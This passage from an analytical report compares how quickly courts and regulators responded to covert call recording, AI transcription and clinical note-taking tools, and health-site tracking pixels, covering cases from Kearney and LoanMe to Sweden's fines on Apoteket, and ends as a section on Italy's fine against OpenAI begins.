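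The legislators also expected individuals to do much of the enforcing through lawsuits. Jesse Unruh, the Assembly speaker who wrote the bill, called the private right of action "perhaps the most effective enforcement mechanism available," as quoted in the California Supreme Court's *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006). But that decision, which settled whether a company could avoid the consent rule by recording Californians from another state, came 39 years after the statute.

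### Recording Californians from Atlanta

In the late 1990s, the Atlanta branch of the brokerage Salomon Smith Barney handled stock options for employees of WorldCom, a large phone company. Two WorldCom employees in California, Kelly Kearney and Mark Levy, later accused the brokers of giving them bad advice. While pursuing that claim, they apparently discovered that the branch had been taping clients' calls without telling them. Georgia law requires only one party's consent to record a call, so the taping was legal there.

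The trial judge dismissed the case, and the Court of Appeal agreed, reasoning that applying California law would amount to a "legalistic 'gotcha'" against companies that recorded calls lawfully where they were. The California Supreme Court instead compared how much each state's policy would be harmed if the other state's law applied. Applying Georgia law would seriously undermine California's policy, because any company could escape the consent rule by moving its phone staff elsewhere, and companies that stayed would be at a disadvantage. Georgia's policy would be barely affected by California law, because the Atlanta branch could keep recording every call as long as it told Californians at the start that it was doing so.

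This resolves the conflict between the two states well, but it also shows how little the consent rule requires of a company. The court reasoned that a customer who objects to being recorded can hang up, but someone who hears the announcement while reporting a stolen credit card will probably stay on the line.

The court let the plaintiffs seek an order against future recording but denied them damages for past recording, because a brokerage could not have known before 2006 which state's law would apply. This was fair to the company, but it meant that the plaintiffs whose case clarified the law received none of the $5,000 per violation that the statute sets as damages.

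The court noted in a footnote that Californians were used to hearing an announcement when a business meant to record a call, so many businesses had evidently been complying already. This is probably the clearest success of any law governing these tools. It is easy to overlook because a company that complies from the start never appears in a case, and there is no delay in enforcement to measure.

### A bank's late warning and an 18-second call

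State prosecutors have also enforced the consent rule. On February 22, 2016, California's attorney general, Kamala Harris, and five district attorneys sued Wells Fargo for failing to tell customers promptly that it was recording their calls. A judge approved an $8.5 million settlement five weeks later, on March 28, according to the Los Angeles Times (2016). The case was presumably resolved so quickly because the two sides had negotiated the terms before the prosecutors filed, as often happens in FTC cases.

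The bank admitted no wrongdoing, but it changed its notices and agreed to set up an internal compliance program, CBS News (2016) reported. Its customers received nothing. The Consumer Federation of California's *Wells Fargo To Pay $8.5 Million In Privacy Case, None To Victims* explained that $7.6 million went to the prosecutors' offices as civil penalties and $500,000 to two consumer organizations. Both sides had agreed that identifying the people the bank had recorded was impractical. At $5,000 per violation, $8.5 million would cover only 1,700 calls, which must be a tiny share of the calls a bank of that size records.

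California added section 632.7 in 1992 to cover calls on cellular and cordless phones. Unlike section 632, it applies even if the conversation isn't confidential. It punishes anyone who, without everyone's consent, "intercepts or receives and intentionally records" such a call, as quoted by the law firm Severson & Werson. Companies argued that this wording covered only outsiders who pick up someone else's call. On that reading, a company could secretly record its own mobile calls with customers as long as they discussed nothing confidential.

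The dispute reached the state's highest court in a case about an 18-second phone call. LoanMe, a lender that had made a loan to Jeremiah Smith's wife, recorded the call with Smith, who was using a cordless phone, and played a beep at the beginning. The trial judge decided that the beep was sufficient notice and that Smith had consented by staying on the line. The Court of Appeal ruled for LoanMe in 2019 on the broader ground that section 632.7 applied only to people who were not parties to the call (Justia's *Smith v. LoanMe, Inc*).

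The California Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Smith v. LoanMe, Inc.* on April 1, 2021, and held that the provision also binds the parties to a call. Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye accepted that the text could conceivably support the narrower reading but thought the legislature had intended broader protection. Courthouse News quoted her as saying that the 2019 ruling was the first published opinion on the question from a California appeals court. So for 27 years, a company that recorded mobile calls had no binding ruling on whether it was breaking the law.

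By the time the courts had settled what the provision meant for parties, phone systems had changed again. Section 632.7 covers calls between a cellular or cordless phone and another telephone, but many call centers now use internet software instead of telephones, and a customer would have no way of knowing which was in use. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026) calls a recent decision, *Guerra v. Papa John's*, "a powerful shield" for companies. It advises them to check whether their call centers contain any traditional landlines or cellular equipment, since the absence of both may defeat a claim.

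### The case against Google

The lawsuits over AI call tools began on October 23, 2023, when Misael Ambriz sued Google over a call to Verizon, whose customer service used Google's Cloud Contact Center AI. The software can answer callers itself or give a human agent a live transcript and suggested replies.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the case, *Ambriz v. Google, LLC*, on June 20, 2024, but allowed Ambriz to revise his complaint. CIPA exempts phone companies and their agents when they are operating their own services, and she considered Google Verizon's agent, according to ClassAction.org's *Google’s Cloud Contact Center AI Records Customer Service Calls Without Consent*. Later versions of the complaint also covered callers to companies that do not run phone networks, such as Home Depot.

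On February 10, 2025, Lin let the revised case proceed. Google had compared its service to a tape recorder and argued that it could not train its models on the calls without its business customers' permission. According to the law firm Goodwin, Lin followed the capability test from the *Javier* session replay case. The plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Google was capable of using the calls to improve its AI models, so it didn't matter at this stage whether Google had done so.

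The test is hard on a vendor that has promised by contract not to use the data, because the promise doesn't change the result. But a caller to Home Depot can't read its contract with Google to check for such a promise.

Lin also found it plausible that Google had read the calls in transit, because its software processed callers' words before the company's staff heard them, or at the same moment. Session replay vendors won on this point in 2025, since their recordings become readable only after the software reassembles them. Vendors of live transcription tools can't easily make the same argument, because their software must process what a caller has just said before it can suggest a useful reply to the agent.

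Other California judges have reasoned similarly. In August 2025, Judge Susan Illston let a case proceed against ConverseNow, whose voice assistant takes orders for restaurants including Domino's. *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (Duane Morris, 2025) reported that she, too, chose the capability test. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) described a San Diego judge doing the same that November in a case against Invoca, which analyzes customer calls for phrases and sentiment. All of these rulings were about the plaintiffs' allegations, which had not yet been proved.

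### Why a dental patient in Illinois lost

Megan Lisota made a very similar complaint about her dentist's phone line and lost. Her clinic, Tru Family Dental, got its phone system through Heartland Dental, which handles administration for dental practices. Heartland had hired RingCentral, an internet phone provider whose software transcribes and summarizes calls as they happen and analyzes callers' tone of voice. Heartland used the software partly to find callers who had not booked an appointment, so that an agent could call them back, typically within ten minutes. Lisota sued Heartland and RingCentral in July 2025, saying nobody had told her about any of this.

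In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC* (2026), Lindsay Jenkins, a federal trial judge in northern Illinois, first accepted that Lisota had suffered an injury a federal court can consider. She reasoned that secretly listening to someone's calls closely resembles the traditional wrong of intrusion on seclusion, however mild the intrusion was. The Ninth Circuit was stricter with Ashley Popa, who lost her session replay case because Microsoft's software had recorded nothing sensitive about her.

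Jenkins nevertheless dismissed the case on January 13, 2026. The federal Wiretap Act does not count a communication service provider's use of equipment "in the ordinary course of its business" as interception. Courts disagree about how closely the listening must relate to the service, so she applied the stricter test, which Lisota preferred. RingCentral sold an "AI-powered" phone system and could not provide live transcripts without listening live. Even under the stricter test, she concluded, the listening was part of the service.

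The results differed mainly because Lisota's original complaint relied only on federal law. CIPA has no exception as broad as the federal one. Its exemption for phone companies had protected Google when the complaint concerned Verizon, but not once the case involved other kinds of business. Jenkins did not need to rely on the federal one-party consent rule, which would have been harder to apply because the complaint did not make clear whether the clinic or Heartland had answered Lisota's calls.

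The two judges also treated AI training in nearly opposite ways. Lin considered Google a possible eavesdropper because it could use the calls to improve its models. Lisota alleged that RingCentral did use calls this way, but Jenkins considered the training incidental to providing the phone service. Jenkins contrasted it with earlier cases in which Google and Facebook had scanned private messages to target advertising. Training on calls can improve transcription, while scanning email for advertising doesn't help the email work, even if the advertising revenue pays for the service.

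That distinction is sensible, and it gives companies a reason to keep customers' calls away from advertisers. But it is weak because the provider largely decides what its business is. A phone company could turn eavesdropping into ordinary business by advertising AI analysis as part of its product. Lisota pressed this point after revising her complaint in February 2026. She alleged that the AI tools were a separate, optional product, according to the National Law Review's *When AI Answers the Phone* (2026). If so, RingCentral could have connected her calls without them.

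Lisota had argued that the defendants' reading would leave the exception without any limit. Jenkins replied that a limit "plainly exists" and that RingCentral was well within it, as Busch quotes in *U.S. judge dismisses lawsuit against DSO*. Jenkins dismissed the case for good on July 24, 2026, according to Becker's Dental's *Judge dismisses AI lawsuit against Heartland Dental*. The resolution lag was just over a year.

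After the January ruling, LexBlog suggested that the court's reasoning might also help defendants against state wiretap claims. That seems more likely for a company like RingCentral, which carries the calls and might qualify as a phone company, than for a vendor that only analyzes them. Farley and Saladrigas concluded that plaintiffs would prefer states with laws like CIPA. Senate Bill 690 ended private pen register suits over websites but did not prevent plaintiffs from choosing those states.

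### Meetings and restaurant orders

*The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) describes two suits from July 2026 that extended these claims beyond customer service centers. One is against Granola, which sells a note-taking app for online meetings. Some competing products join a meeting as a visible participant, but Granola advertised that other people "won't know it's there." The plaintiff had never used Granola. She says that someone else in her meetings did, and that the app captured her words without her consent.

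The other suit concerns SoundHound, which takes phone orders for restaurant chains. According to the complaint, SoundHound's system answers the call itself and transcribes it, so the company could argue that it was a party to the conversation and not an eavesdropper. That argument would be weaker after *LoanMe*, because the plaintiff relies on section 632.7, which binds parties too. Section 632.7 also doesn't require her to show that a restaurant order is confidential.

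Companies' usual defense is that callers knew about the recording. MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026) reports Google's argument that its business customers had told callers that they would record the calls and that outside service providers would use them. If the announcements were that specific, this is a strong defense. Farley and Saladrigas doubted that the standard announcement, "this call may be recorded," would be enough when an outside company is analyzing the conversation live. Callers who hear it probably expect a supervisor to review the recording later.

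### AI notes in the examination room

Doctors use similar software during visits. The doctor starts a recording on a phone or other device, which sends the audio to a vendor whose software drafts a note for the patient's medical record. This lets the doctor look at the patient instead of a keyboard.

AI note-takers appear to reduce burnout among clinicians. A study from October 2025 followed 263 doctors and other clinicians in six health systems. Among those in outpatient clinics, the share reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with the software, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Ambient AI Lawsuit Highlights Importance of Patient Consent* (2026), a sponsored article. That is a short period, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from the novelty of having it. Still, even half of that 13-point drop would be valuable if it lasted. A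 nurse practitioner at Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio told a local television station that the software saved typing, made notes more accurate and improved her work-life balance.

Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, was an early target of patients' lawsuits. A patient filed a class action against it on November 26, 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, the patient alleges that Sharp started using one of these tools in April 2025, recorded visits without consent, and sent the audio to its vendor's servers, where the vendor's staff could access it. The class could exceed 100,000 patients. At $5,000 per violation, one violation per patient would total more than $500 million.

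The most troubling allegation is that patients' charts said they had been told about the recording and had agreed to it, when neither was true. Fisher Phillips advised businesses to turn off any feature that inserts such a statement automatically, which suggests that a default setting could produce the false entries without anyone at Sharp lying. A clinic that checked only its own records would then miss the problem, because every chart would show consent.

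An April 2026 suit in federal court made similar claims against Sutter Health and another provider. Like Sharp, Sutter used software from Abridge, one of the main vendors. In November, *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reported a suit in Pennsylvania involving Abridge and Allegheny Health Network. Later that month, *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) reported a suit against Dayton Children's. A parent alleges that nobody told her family about the recording and that Abridge used children's conversations to improve its products. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations and says its tools comply with HIPAA.

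HIPAA is less of an obstacle for these tools than it was for the Meta Pixel. Abridge signs business associate agreements with its clients, so a hospital can generally send Abridge the audio it needs to write a note without asking each patient for written authorization. The plaintiffs in California therefore rely on CIPA and the state's medical confidentiality law. Section 632 of CIPA suits their claims because it covers confidential conversations held in person, which plainly include a patient's visit with a doctor, and it applies to the participants as well as to outsiders.

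Clinicians could also comply without losing much of the benefit, by asking at the start of each visit and writing notes the old way for patients who refuse. Asking properly takes longer than playing a recorded announcement, however. In a 2024 study of 18 clinicians and 103 patients, which Becker's Hospital Review also cites, patients' comfort with the recording was related to how much they trusted the clinic and how much detail they heard. A patient in therapy might also readily agree to a better medical note but refuse to let a vendor train its software on the conversation. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* reported in June 2026 that mental health providers were increasingly using AI to record sessions, and that both patients and practitioners were worried.

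If a clinic and a patient disagree about whether she consented, the audio might settle the matter, but she may not be able to get it. Sharp allegedly told a patient that its vendor kept recordings for about 30 days. According to the American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, a Washington State judge ruled that patients have no right to these recordings because they resemble a doctor's handwritten notes. The comparison fits how clinics use the audio, but handwritten notes don't contain the patient's exact words.

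### How quickly the lawsuits came

The table gives the time from deployment to the first known suit against each business. This time combines the discovery lag with the response lag for private plaintiffs. The table omits Verizon and Google's other customers because it is unclear when they switched on Google's software.

| Business and vendor | In use by | Suit | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartland Dental, RingCentral | Mid-2023, if the software analyzed all of Lisota's calls | July 2025 | About 24 |
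| Sharp HealthCare, Abridge | April 2025 (alleged) | November 2025 | About 7 |
| Dayton Children's, Abridge | May 2025 (alleged) | Reported November 2026 | About 18 |

Flo's users sued 55 months after Meta began collecting their data. The AI suits came much sooner. The statute's age can't fully explain the difference, because CIPA was also in force throughout Flo's history. It probably mattered more that the AI tools were easier to find than Flo's transmission of users' cycle days to Meta, which nobody advertised. Fisher Phillips warned, as did Farley and Saladrigas, that vendors advertise which companies use their products and that plaintiffs' lawyers use the customer lists to find companies to sue. Local television had covered the software at Dayton Children's around the time the complaint says its clinics adopted it.

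The seven months at Sharp also understate how long the response to the technology as a whole took. Clinics were testing AI note-takers by 2024, and the 2025 report that Becker's Hospital Review cites found that 22% of healthcare organizations had adopted AI tools built for their field. Most of those organizations have presumably never been sued over the tools.

Early lawsuits have not been resolved quickly either. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) reported that plaintiffs were still filing new cases over voice agents and meeting note-takers in October 2026. Ambriz was by then on his third amended complaint. Google was still asking the court to dismiss it that September, 35 months after he sued (MLex, *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case*, 2026).

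## The lags compared: causes, and what shortened them

Lawyers sued over AI call tools soon after companies deployed them, but Google was still asking for a dismissal almost three years after the first suit against it. In other cases, most of the delay came at other stages. The table gives the lags in months, up to early December 2026, for the main American cases with enough dates to measure at least one lag.

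| Tool | Case | Discovery lag | Response lag | Resolution lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Pharmatrak | The lawsuit produced the evidence | None | 39 |
| Pixel | GoodRx | At least 30 | 35 (FTC) | About 0 |
| Pixel | BetterHelp | At least 15 | About 36 (FTC) | 4.5 |
| Pixel | Cerebral | 41, ended by its own report | 13 (FTC) | About 0 |
| App SDK | Flo | 32 | 23 (FTC and users) | About 0 (FTC); 69 (Google, Flo and Flurry); over 70 (Meta) |
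| Pixel | Houston Methodist | 54 to 66 | Under 1 (patient suing Meta) | Over 53, pending |
| Pixel | NewYork-Presbyterian | 72 | 18 (New York) | About 0 |
| Pixel | Hims & Hers | Unknown | 43 (FTC) | 4, pending |
| Session replay | FullStory's clients | Unknown | About 36 (visitors) | Under 24 in most early replay suits |
| Session replay | Assurance IQ (Javier) | 15 for both lags together | Included at left | 37 |
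| Session replay | NaviStone (Popa) | Unknown | Under 24 (visitors) | About 84, then sent back to state court |
| Call recording | Wells Fargo | Unknown | Unknown | 1 |
| AI transcription | Google (Ambriz) | Unknown | Unknown | At least 35, pending |
| AI transcription | Heartland Dental | About 24 for both lags together | Included at left | 12 |
| AI transcription | Sharp HealthCare | About 7 for both lags together | Included at left | 12, pending |

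Discovery took longest for pixels on hospital websites, at four and a half to six years. The pattern is more mixed for health apps and online clinics. The FTC took about as long to act on GoodRx as Consumer Reports had taken to expose it, while the private case over Flo lasted longer than both earlier stages combined.

Nobody knows when most websites started using session replay, so only the later stages can be compared. The first suits over FullStory came after three years. Most early replay suits ended within two years, but Javier's and Popa's, which went to appeal, lasted three and seven years. The AI transcription suits are too recent to show a pattern. The longest delay for ordinary call recording was the 39 years Californians waited for a ruling on calls recorded from another state, which falls outside all three lags.

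The FTC investigates before it files, while private plaintiffs mostly investigate afterwards, so it is fairer to measure the lag from the first public evidence to the remedy. New York took 18 months to obtain a remedy from NewYork-Presbyterian. The FTC took 23 months with Flo, 35 with GoodRx and 41 with BetterHelp. Flo's users waited 92 months for their settlements with three of the companies they had sued.

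The fifteen cases in the table are a small sample, and they are there mostly because somebody sued. Ghani and colleagues found the Meta Pixel on 2,121 health sites in 2022, while the FTC brought five health tracking cases in the next two years. Nobody has ever brought a case against the typical clinic with a pixel, so its response lag has no end date.

### How long agencies usually take

OCR's pixel cases seem to be slow largely because the agency is slow with everything. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *OCR Enforcement Activity* reviewed the 20 settlements and penalties that OCR announced over about a year from January 2024. An average of 57 months had passed since the complaint or breach report, with a median of 62 and a range of 14 to 88. Only three of the 20 matters concerned an unauthorized disclosure without hacking, the category a pixel case would fall into.

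These figures make the lack of pixel penalties from the HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) less surprising. Novant reported its pixel in August 2022, and a case that took the median time would end in October 2027. Most complaints also never lead to a penalty. OCR resolved 28,228 complaints in 2024, nine of them with a settlement or penalty. It reported that 12 breach investigations also ended in a settlement or penalty that year. The slow pace is not new. The HIPAA Journal earlier reported an insurer's finding that OCR's cases took an average of 4.3 years to close, up from 3.6.

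The FTC's pace is harder to measure because all its data security investigations are nonpublic, according to an explanation by FTC official Mark Eichorn that the blogger Dissent (2015) reposted in *If the FTC comes to call*. Eichorn also said that a news report can start an investigation. The Hims complaint, however, gives the date of the agency's first formal demand, which was 33 months before the suit.

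European authorities have broader powers but aren't obviously faster. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, they can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for severe violations. In a briefing for the European Parliament, *Newly proposed rules to strengthen GDPR enforcement in cross-border cases*, Mildebrath (2024) reports that the proceedings behind a €1.2 billion fine on Meta took 10 years and cost an estimated €10 million.

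Cross-border cases need an extra round of agreement. The authority in the country where the company is based drafts a decision, the other authorities can object, and a joint board settles any disagreements they can't resolve. Ireland's regulator, which is responsible for several of the largest technology companies, rejects the criticism that it enforces too little. By April 2023, it had concluded 75% of the cross-border complaints it led.

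From April 2027, a new EU regulation will give authorities 15 months to finish ordinary cross-border investigations, with extensions for complex ones, according to eucrim's *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*. Austria's experience is a reason to doubt that a deadline will be enough. The law gives its authority six months to decide a case, but three years for a decision on a cookie banner is not unusual, according to noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU*. Noyb campaigns on privacy and brings complaints itself, so it isn't neutral, but the gap it reports is large.

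### Sweden's fines over the Meta Pixel

The closest European parallel to the American pixel cases concerns Apoteket, a state-owned Swedish pharmacy chain. According to *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2024), a decision by IMY, Sweden's data protection authority, Apoteket had used the Meta Pixel since 2017. On January 19, 2020, its staff switched on automatic advanced matching, which collects contact details. Apoteket later said it hadn't needed the feature.

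From then on, when a customer who had accepted marketing cookies bought something, Meta received her hashed contact details together with the product number. Apoteket had deliberately kept prescription drugs out of this data, but not tests for sexually transmitted infections, morning-after pills or ostomy supplies. If a customer had logged in with an electronic ID, the pixel also sent a hash of her national identity number, which it had misclassified as a phone number. Apoteket estimated that the sharing affected at most 930,000 people.

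Apoteket had a procedure for reviewing new features, but the employees who turned this one on skipped it. The company suggested that they may have done so because the feature took almost no work to activate. Management learned about the problem from outsiders after press reports. On April 25, 2022, Apoteket switched off the pixel and reported itself to IMY, which opened an inquiry in May. On August 29, 2024, IMY fined it 37 million kronor, or about $3.4 million by PPC Land's conversion.

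The discovery lag was 27 months, counted from the day the matching began, and the fine came 28 months after the report, not counting any appeal. That was a long time given that Apoteket had admitted the basic facts on the first day. IMY asked only whether the company had taken suitable measures to keep the data secure, so it didn't have to prove a broken promise or an interception in transit. The FTC did have to build a case about what Cerebral had told its customers, and it took 13 months after that company reported itself.

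IMY took about as long to fine companies over other pixels. It fined the online pharmacy Apohem 8 million kronor 27 months after receiving the company's report. IMY heard from Avanza Bank in June 2021, and Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Data Protection Authority ruling in investigation into Avanza Bank’s use* dates the bank's 15 million kronor fine to June 2024.

Sweden penalized Apoteket more heavily than the FTC penalized GoodRx, at about $3.70 for each person possibly affected compared with less than three cents per user. But Kry, an online health service, had a faulty pixel for almost two years and received only a reprimand, according to IMY's *Final decision under the General Data Protection Regulation* (2025).

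### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

David Collingridge gave the best-known account of why society controls technology late in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a new technology is easy to change, but its social consequences "cannot be predicted early in the life of the technology" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, 2018). By the time people discover the bad consequences, the technology is part of the economy and hard to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that the consequences are hard to predict because a young technology is still changing, and its effects become evident only as people deploy it and build it into their routines.

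Pixels fit this dilemma only partly. The Georgetown review showed in February 2000 what a page address could reveal to an advertising company, 15 years before Facebook released its current pixel. Pixels were also technically easy to remove even after they were in wide use, since Houston Methodist removed its pixel within days of defending it. But the habit of measuring visitors and advertising to them had become entrenched. About a year after OCR's bulletin, 96% of sampled hospital websites still sent data to outside companies.

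The poor fit may not be Collingridge's fault. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) found that writers on responsible innovation cite his dilemma much more than they engage with his work.

Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, put more of the blame for what they call the "pacing problem" on the law. Marchant's own chapter argues that technology has accelerated while legislatures, agencies and courts have slowed, and that statutes assume the facts of the year they were written. In one of his examples, an American air pollution law, Congress tied the requirements to a particular ozone standard even though the same law ordered the environmental agency to keep updating that standard.

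Slow lawmaking can't be the main cause of the lags in the table, because the FTC collected money from GoodRx, and New York from NewYork-Presbyterian, under laws already in force when those organizations installed their pixels. The Health Breach Notification Rule is still a good example of the pacing problem. The FTC opened its review in 2020 and finished in April 2024, more than three years after GoodRx had stopped the sharing that the new wording plainly covered.

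### Testing the explanations

The causes of the lags in the table differ by stage. Much of the delay in discovery arose because the tracking was invisible. Apoteket's own management didn't know what its pixel was sending, and customers had even less chance of finding out. IMY's *Administrative fines against Apoteket and Apohem for transferring personal data to Meta* found that neither pharmacy had procedures that would have revealed the transfers.

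Regulators often did nothing even after researchers had documented these practices. The surveys by Libert and Robinson apparently led to no enforcement action, perhaps because neither singled out a company that had broken a promise. But the Princeton session replay study did single out such a company, Walgreens, and the researchers presented their findings at an FTC event. Invisibility therefore can't explain why private plaintiffs, rather than the FTC, brought the test cases.

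Badly fitting statutes mattered more once a case had begun. ActiveProspect won in 2025 because it hadn't read anyone's answers in transit, a requirement that suits someone listening in on a phone call better than software that stores everything for later. But an old law can fit well. The ban on deceptive practices is older than the internet, and it covered GoodRx's broken privacy promise. A modern statute doesn't guarantee quick enforcement either. The GDPR had been in force for 20 months when Apoteket turned on advanced matching, and the sharing continued for another 27 months.

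Carter and Marchant, in the same collection on the pacing problem, discuss writing laws as broad principles instead of detailed rules. Principles adapt better to new technology but can leave companies unsure what they must do. California's pen register provision had the same drawback because its wording was broad, although it was not a principle of this kind. A small business owner could hardly have guessed that it covered the business's website.

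OCR is the obvious example supporting the view that agencies lacked staff. Britain's regulator is another. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) describes interviews with its case officers, which showed that limited resources affected its priorities and made it prefer cooperation to confrontation. PPC Land reported that most European authorities consider their resources insufficient. Ireland's authority had 220 staff, compared with 1,094 in Germany.

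Two facts weaken the
explanation that short staffing delayed the HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR), though they don't refute it. New York settled with a hospital within 18 months under the same federal law that OCR enforces. OCR's backlog also shrank, from 9,680 unresolved complaints carried into 2023 to 2,955 carried into 2024, yet it still doesn't appear to have penalized anyone over a pixel. However, closing thousands of simple complaints may not free the specialists a pixel case needs.

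Staffing and law do not fully explain the differences between countries either. The GDPR took effect across the EU on one day, but *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) dates the first recorded enforcement in Austria, Germany and Hungary to 2018 and in Malta to February 2019. It lists capacity, the number of complaints and how well companies already complied as possible reasons.

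Weak penalties are a poor explanation for the length of cases. The FTC usually can't fine a first offender under the FTC Act, yet it settled with Flo within 23 months of the exposé. Ireland has imposed €4.5 billion in GDPR fines, according to IAPP, and Digital Watch's *New EU rules aim to accelerate GDPR complaint handling* puts the unpaid amount at more than €4 billion. A company facing a very large fine has a strong reason to appeal. Some complain that authorities rarely fine anyone, and noyb's *Data Protection Day* calculated that only 1.3% of European cases from 2018 to 2023 led to a fine, but that figure includes disputes too minor to deserve one.

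Some companies kept sharing data because it was profitable. GoodRx built advertising campaigns around its customers' drug purchases, and California alleges that Hims continued sharing data for more than a year after GoodRx settled. Apoteket, by contrast, told IMY that advanced matching had hardly increased its sales. Many organizations seem to have made little use of the data they sent.

Meta's defaults are a better explanation for those organizations, since websites mostly kept settings such as the automatic collection of button clicks. Apoteket doesn't fit this explanation neatly either, because advanced matching stayed off until its own employees turned it on.

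Courts and politics obstructed OCR, most visibly when Judge Pittman vacated part of its bulletin, but they can't explain why OCR brought no case over patient portals, where the hospitals had not contested its position. IMY took more than two years even though it had clear jurisdiction and the company admitted the facts.

### The case for waiting

Some delay may be useful. Andrew Askland, introducing the collection by Marchant and colleagues, rejects the argument that the law should leave a new technology alone until ordinary disputes arise over it, partly because a technology can become "locked in" before anyone examines it. But the argument is stronger if it concerns only punishment. A company should be able to find out what the law forbids before it is punished for breaking it, and contested cases are one of the main ways to find out.

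*When Congress Makes No Policy Choice*, a law review article, notes that the FTC's recent data security cases rest on the vague ban on unfair practices and that companies settled all but one. When LabMD, a medical laboratory, fought, an appeals court found the FTC's order too vague to enforce. The FTC's orders had changed little for most of two decades, but DFRLab (2024) found that they became more specific after that ruling. LabMD's challenge therefore probably gave later defendants clearer instructions.

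Waiting brings this benefit only if a court is considering the question. No judge considered GoodRx's conduct in the 35 months after the exposé, and the case then settled without a court ruling on the FTC's reading of its rule. California companies recorded mobile calls for 27 years without a published appeals court opinion on whether section 632.7 applied to them.

A regulator can also bring an early case without a harsh penalty. In the Salomon Smith Barney case, the California Supreme Court clarified the rule but refused damages for past recordings. Norway's data protection authority inspected six websites with tracking pixels, mainly to raise awareness, according to the EDPB, the joint board of Europe's authorities. In June 2025 it fined one and reprimanded the other five, including an online pharmacy, Digital Policy Alert reported. A reprimand probably wouldn't stop a company that makes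 substantial money from the data. For the many companies that don't, it provides the clarity that supporters of delay want, without making patients wait years.

### Which levers worked fastest

The table ranks seven kinds of action by how soon they had a visible effect, counting from the first public evidence where possible. Private suits come last because most took years, although Pharmatrak shut down within four months of the first suit against it.

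| Lever | Measured time | What it achieved | What it cost or missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform rule | 1 day | Apple ordered iPhone apps to disclose screen recording or remove it | Nobody knew how many apps complied. Websites and Android apps were unaffected |
| Press investigation with technical proof | Days after reporters called | At least seven of 33 hospitals removed the pixel from booking pages before publication | Reporters could test only a few organizations |
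| Breach reporting duty | Same day (Apoteket) to 22 months (Kaiser) | Three American reports covered nearly 18 million people | Companies must first recognize the sharing as a breach |
| Agency guidance and warning letters | 5.5 months (OCR's bulletin), 13 months (joint letters) | Some health centers removed Google Analytics | Those centers lost their traffic figures. The letters had no clear separate effect |
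| Government case under an existing general statute | 12 to 41 months | Payments, and a permanent ban on GoodRx sharing health data for advertising | Each case bound only one company |
| Changed vendor defaults | 13 months to appear, 40 to reach 53 of 72 health sites tested | Meta received fewer details from thousands of possible visitors' clicks and forms | Domains and cookies still reached Meta, and some businesses disputed their restrictions |
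| Private suits | Up to 92 months for payment (Flo) | $59.5 million in the Flo settlements and a verdict against Meta | High legal fees, and mass suits that cost CIPA political support |

These times aren't independent. The Markup's investigation came before the suit against Meta, the hospitals' breach reports and OCR's bulletin, which cited the investigation. Apple already had a rule against secret recording but enforced it only after TechCrunch's report. The speed of other enforcement therefore partly reflects how quickly people acted on evidence journalists had published. Without such evidence, a platform can leave a rule unenforced for years even if enforcing it takes a day.

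Breach reports seem to have helped the FTC more than other regulators. The FTC took 12 or 13 months to act against the two companies that reported themselves, and 23 to 36 months to act against Flo, GoodRx, BetterHelp and Premom, which journalists or a watchdog had exposed. But IMY took 27 to 36 months after similar reports, and OCR received reports from three large health systems but penalized none of them over a pixel. A report saves investigators from having to discover the practice, but the agency still has to prioritize the case.

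Changing Meta's defaults probably achieves the most for the effort, despite its place in the table, because one company's decision affects thousands of websites. The 13 months before the restricted mode appeared include the time Meta took to decide to introduce it. A legal duty to protect health sites by default could have eliminated that decision time, though regulators would still have needed to test the result.

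Regulators could shorten the discovery lag most by inspecting websites themselves, which they rarely seem to have done. The Markup saw what a hospital's booking page sent to Facebook without needing a subpoena. Norway's authority inspected only six websites, but a regulator that did this every year could find a new pixel within months of its installation, at least on pages that don't require a patient's login.

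## What the record suggests about response times for AI oversight

Regulators have acted much sooner against some AI products than they did against tracking pixels. Italy restricted ChatGPT ten days after a data breach at the service. Britain opened a formal investigation into sexualized images from the chatbot Grok a week after it first contacted the company responsible. Both products changed within weeks, but neither case is known to have produced a lasting penalty. The table gives dates for four cases, using the same six steps as before.

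| Date | ChatGPT, Italy | Rite Aid's facial recognition, FTC | Companion chatbots, FTC | Grok's images, Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | November 30, 2022 | 2012 | Varies by product | Not dated |
| First public evidence | March 2023 | July 28, 2020 | 2024 at the latest | By January 5, 2026 |
| First official warning | March 30, 2023 (binding order) | 2023 (to all users of biometrics) | September 2025 (inquiry) | January 5, 2026 |
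| First official case | January 26, 2024 | December 19, 2023 | None known | January 12, 2026 (investigation) |
| Final remedy | €15 million fine, annulled March 18, 2026 | Settlement filed with the case | None known | None known |
| Change in practice | April 2023 | 2020, according to the company | Voluntary limits for minors at one company | January 14, 2026, but incomplete |

### How Italy's fine on OpenAI failed

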